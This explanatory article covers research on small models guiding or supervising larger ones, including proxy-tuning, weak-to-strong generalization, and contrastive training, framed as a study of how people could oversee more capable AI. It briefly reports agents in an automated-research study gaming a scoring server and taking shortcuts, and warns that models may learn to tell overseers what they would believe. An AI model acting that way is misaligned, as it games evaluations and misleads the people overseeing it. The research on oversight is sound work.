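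Developers could also train models on bytes from the start, which would give them all the same vocabulary. *Byte Language Models* (2026) tested drafters of 50 million and 200 million weights with a large model of 1 billion. When all the models used bytes, the large one accepted about 3.4 times as many tokens per pass as when ordinary models of the same sizes were used, but each token was shorter, so it accepted about the same amount of text. The comparison was a simulation that counted only the large model's passes. A byte drafter takes more steps to write the same text, so the byte models could still be slower.

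#### Proxy-tuning between two developers' models

The ByteSampler paper used the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 1B to proxy-tune Llama 3.1 8B. The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the Llama model, from Meta, have different tokenisers. The AlpacaEval 2 score is a win rate corrected for length, and the other two scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | OLMo 2 1B, tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, proxy-tuned |
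|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* states that the combination consistently outperformed the small tuned model, but the two scored the same on AlpacaEval 2, so the large model did not improve the result there.

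The result on word problems is the most impressive. The five worked examples in the prompt already showed the untuned Llama model what an answer should look like, and the combination still scored 21 points higher than the better of its two parts. On MMLU, the prompt contained no examples, and the untuned model scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of the improvement there may come from answering in the required form, although the combination also beat the small tuned model by 24 points. The researchers did not report scores for a directly tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these tests, so the results don't show how much of the benefit of direct tuning remained after the change of vocabulary.

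## How does guidance while generating differ from training a strong model on a weak one's answers?

Developers can also train a large model on labels or answers that a small model produces. Only labels or text pass between the models, so they don't need to share a vocabulary. After training, the large model runs alone, whereas proxy-tuning needs its small models for every response.

The strong student often outperforms its weak teacher, even though training rewards it for giving the teacher's answers, right or wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To study this with the models of the time, they used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the more capable system.

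### The experiment and its measure

For each task, Burns and colleagues trained three models:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels. This is the teacher, which then labelled new examples and got some of them wrong.
2. They fine-tuned a large model on the teacher's labels. This is the student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best that the large model could do. This is the ceiling.

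The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, or 0.6. A value of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it matches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes. The measure is relative, so a high value doesn't imply high accuracy.

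The models were untuned members of the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pre-train as the smallest. The results are three years old, but later work still uses them as its baseline.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on the teacher's labels |
|---|---|
| 22 language tests with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
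| Chess puzzles (finding the best first move) | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Reward modelling (predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer) | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every combination. But the results were worst for reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback may work poorly for systems more capable than people.

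"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tests several remedies. One adds a term to the training that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it did little or made things worse when the two models were close in size. Another remedy uses a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one. This clearly helped on chess, but only slightly on language tests and not at all on reward modelling.

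### Learning the teacher's mistakes

On a task with two possible answers, a student is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong label. In the example above, suppose that the student agrees with 90% of the teacher's correct labels and 55% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy is then

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.72

and it agrees with the teacher on 0.54 + 0.22 = 76% of all examples. A student that was always right would agree with this teacher only 60% of the time, so the higher figure shows that it has copied some mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern on all three kinds of task.

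Copying became a bigger problem as training went on. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on the language tests and 5 on reward modelling, but finding that moment requires correct labels, which a real overseer wouldn't have. With unlimited data, the student should copy the teacher perfectly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a large study of trained language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was far more capable than its teacher.

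Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained model has trouble fitting another model's errors. They also warn that human errors may be easier to copy, because a model trained on a lot of human writing is good at predicting what people would say. Such a model could learn to give the answer its overseer would believe, even when it could give a better one.

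#### Which mistakes carry over

Theorists have since worked out which errors a student inherits. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, summarise the main idea: the student takes over the errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. For a simple kind of student, which fits a weighted combination of fixed features, they give an exact formula. With errors measured as average squares,

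student's error = floor + inherited part of the teacher's error

where the floor is the error the student would have with correct labels.

In one of their examples, the teacher's error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The formula gives these figures if the floor is 2 and the teacher's error consists of two parts, 1 and 4. If the student filters out the larger part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is better than the teacher's. If it inherits the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the teacher's. The teacher's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how much a student will learn from it.

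Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data can't show which case applies. They construct two situations that can't be told apart without some correct labels, although training on one teacher's labels helps in the first and does harm in the second. The theory doesn't cover full fine-tuning of a language model, but it gives a reason to doubt that an overseer could confirm success without any trustworthy answers.

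### Recent attempts to recover more of the gap

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, published by Anthropic in April 2026, reports the highest recent share of the gap recovered. The teacher was a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, and the student was an untuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for judging chat replies and recovered at best 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as autonomous researchers, then recovered 0.97 within five days.

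In one of the methods they found, which scored 0.93, most of the knowledge comes from the student, so the weak labels may have to supply very little. The method searches the student's internal states for a pattern that separates good replies from bad ones. The search uses no labels, so it can't tell which side is the good one. The method picks the side that agrees with the teacher on most examples. It also gives more weight in training to examples where the pattern and the teacher agree.

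The 0.97 calls for some caution because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct answers. This let them choose among methods using information that an overseer of a more capable system would lack. They also looked for shortcuts. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. The researchers disqualified such entries.

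The best method carried over only partly to new data. It recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human result. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of eliciting the model's judgements was too crude, because they asked only for a one-token choice between two replies.

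*Trust Functions* (2026) tries to separate the teacher's good labels from its bad ones by training a network to predict, from the teacher's internal states, whether each label is correct. It repeats the procedure over a chain of increasingly large students and reports better results than when the first teacher trains the largest student directly.

What the student already knows also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning with few examples, noisy rewards, or rewards derived from the model's own answers. This supervision was weak in a similar sense, though it didn't come from a small teacher. Models improved on new problems when their training reward rose slowly, while those that reached their maximum reward quickly had memorised the training data. An untuned Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion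 weights failed in all three settings, but succeeded after further pre-training on relevant text and fine-tuning on written-out reasoning.

### Using contrast to write the training text

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) joins the two lines of work. It applies contrast to a small model before and after alignment, meaning training on preferences between responses, and uses the resulting text to train a larger model. The aim is to remove some of the noise and bias in the small model's ordinary answers. With q for the small model before alignment and q⁺ for the same model afterwards, the method works like this:

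1. For each prompt, the small pair writes a response token by token. The program scores each candidate token by log q⁺ − k × log q, where k is between 0 and 1, and a plausibility threshold removes tokens that q⁺ considers unlikely.
2. Developers fine-tune the large model on these responses.
3. The fine-tuned large model writes its own response to each prompt.
4. Developers train the large model further to prefer the small pair's response to its own, using direct preference optimisation, a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

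At k = 0, the small pair produces the aligned small model's ordinary output. The best results came from k between 0.5 and 0.7. Apart from the overall scale of the scores, this is the adjustable contrastive formula with β = k/(1 − k), so those values of k correspond to β between 1 and about 2.3.

In the last step, the program labels the small pair's response as better without comparing the two responses. The paper argues that this label should be right on average, because contrast favours text with a high implicit reward. That reward correlated strongly with a separate reward model's scores, but it still comes from the small pair.

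The experiments used small models with 3 billion weights to train large ones with 7 or 8 billion. All of them had already learned to follow instructions. The table gives the average of four win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and a similar test, Arena-Hard.

| Model | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | Llama 3, 3B and 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model after alignment | 37.8 | 31.3 |
| Large model before training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
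| Large, trained on the unaligned small model's answers | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Large, trained on the aligned small model's ordinary answers | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Large, trained on contrastive answers | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Large, with the preference step added | 52.7 | 41.6 |

(For the small Llama model, the paper prints an average of 29.6, but its four scores average 31.3.)

Plain training on the aligned small model's answers barely helped. Replacing them with contrastive answers added 12.1 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Llama. This comparison isolates the effect of the contrast. The preference step added nearly five more points in each family. Students in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* also learned better from contrastive text. Their raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was higher even than that of students trained on the best of five ordinary responses. But none of their teachers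 was smaller than its student, so those results don't concern weak supervision.

The word "weak" can mislead here too, because the aligned small models scored higher on average than the large models did before training. The large models still contributed something, since small models trained the same way on their own contrastive text reached 45.5 and 34.6, about seven points below the trained large models. The comparison doesn't include large models aligned directly on the original preference data, so there is no ceiling for calculating how much of the gap was recovered.

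The gains were also larger when the small model was closer in size to the large one, but they were limited to preferred answers. On GSM8K, the full method changed the large models' accuracy by less than half a point, while plain training on a small model's answers lowered it by four to five points.

### What the small model contributes in each method

All of these methods use a small model to help a large one, but they need very different things from it.

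| Method | What the small model contributes | Effect of its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Errors to move away from | Useful if the large model makes the same ones less often |
| Exact speculative decoding | Guesses that save time, but no information in the output | Slower generation |
| Proxy-tuning | A learned preference, applied to every token | A wrong correction can enter the text |
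| Passage scoring | A learned preference, applied to finished passages | The program may keep a worse passage |
| Weak supervision | Labels or answers | The large model may learn the mistake |
| Contrastive weak-to-strong generalisation | Answers that exaggerate a learned preference | The large model may learn the mistake |

In exact speculative decoding, the large model checks the small model's output, which is the reverse of a less capable overseer correcting a more capable system. Contrastive decoding doesn't resemble oversight either, because an overseer has to be right about something, and the small model is useful here for its predictable errors. Using a more capable small model can make the result worse.

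Proxy-tuning and passage scoring come closer, since the small models have learned which responses people want and use this to guide a model that writes better than they do. In passage scoring, the small model is like a reviewer who can't write the report but can choose between drafts. Weak supervision is the closest match to how developers use human feedback today, because training changes the student based on the teacher's best judgement.

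The weak model's errors also have different effects in weak supervision and guidance. Suppose a teacher model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 30% wrong at random. A program that follows its verdict on each new review will also be wrong 30% of the time. A student trained on 10,000 of its labels can do much better, because random errors follow no pattern and a simple rule that fits most of the labels will be nearly right. But if the errors are all on sarcastic reviews, a student that can recognise sarcasm may learn to get those reviews wrong, and it will keep doing so when the teacher is no longer used. Guidance can't average out errors over many examples in this way, but it leaves the large model's weights unchanged, and a developer can change or remove the guide at any time.

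A guide therefore has to be reliable when it intervenes, and a very small one often isn't. In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a guide with 4 million weights that accepts or rejects each token generated by models with 3 to 8 billion. For most tokens, its decision was close to a coin toss. They let it intervene only when it was confident and the word carried some meaning, which skipped about half of the tokens. On three sets of safety prompts, an automatic judge preferred the result to constant guidance in 14 of 15 comparisons. With Mistral models, though, skipping the uncertain tokens reduced harmlessness in eight of nine comparisons, and the improvement was in helpfulness.

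### Was the answer already within the small model's reach?

On a hopeful reading, a strong model needs only a rough indication of what people want. Burns and colleagues argue that the teacher only has to draw out abilities the student already has, and their students did give right answers where their teachers were wrong. The weak-to-strong search described in an earlier section also improved models that were better than their guides. Prior exposure to the task doesn't fully explain such gains. In one test, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to train a much stronger vision model that had previously been trained without labels, and the student clearly outperformed AlexNet.

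On a narrower reading, nearly all the tests involved behaviour that the small model could already manage fairly well. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their teachers on correct labels first. Many of their language tests also involved behaviour that was easy to elicit from the largest models, which did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as with fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues picked a teacher that did better than chance on their tasks, and the small models in the contrastive experiment already scored higher than their students. The students recovered almost nothing on chess, where the smallest teachers were poor.

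Both readings fit the evidence because they use "reach" in different senses. The students got some individual examples right that their teachers got wrong, but on tasks the teachers could partly do. A human overseer might instead be able to judge easy cases reliably but not hard ones. With no useful labels for the hard cases, the student would have to apply what it learned from the easy ones, which Burns and colleagues call easy-to-hard generalisation.
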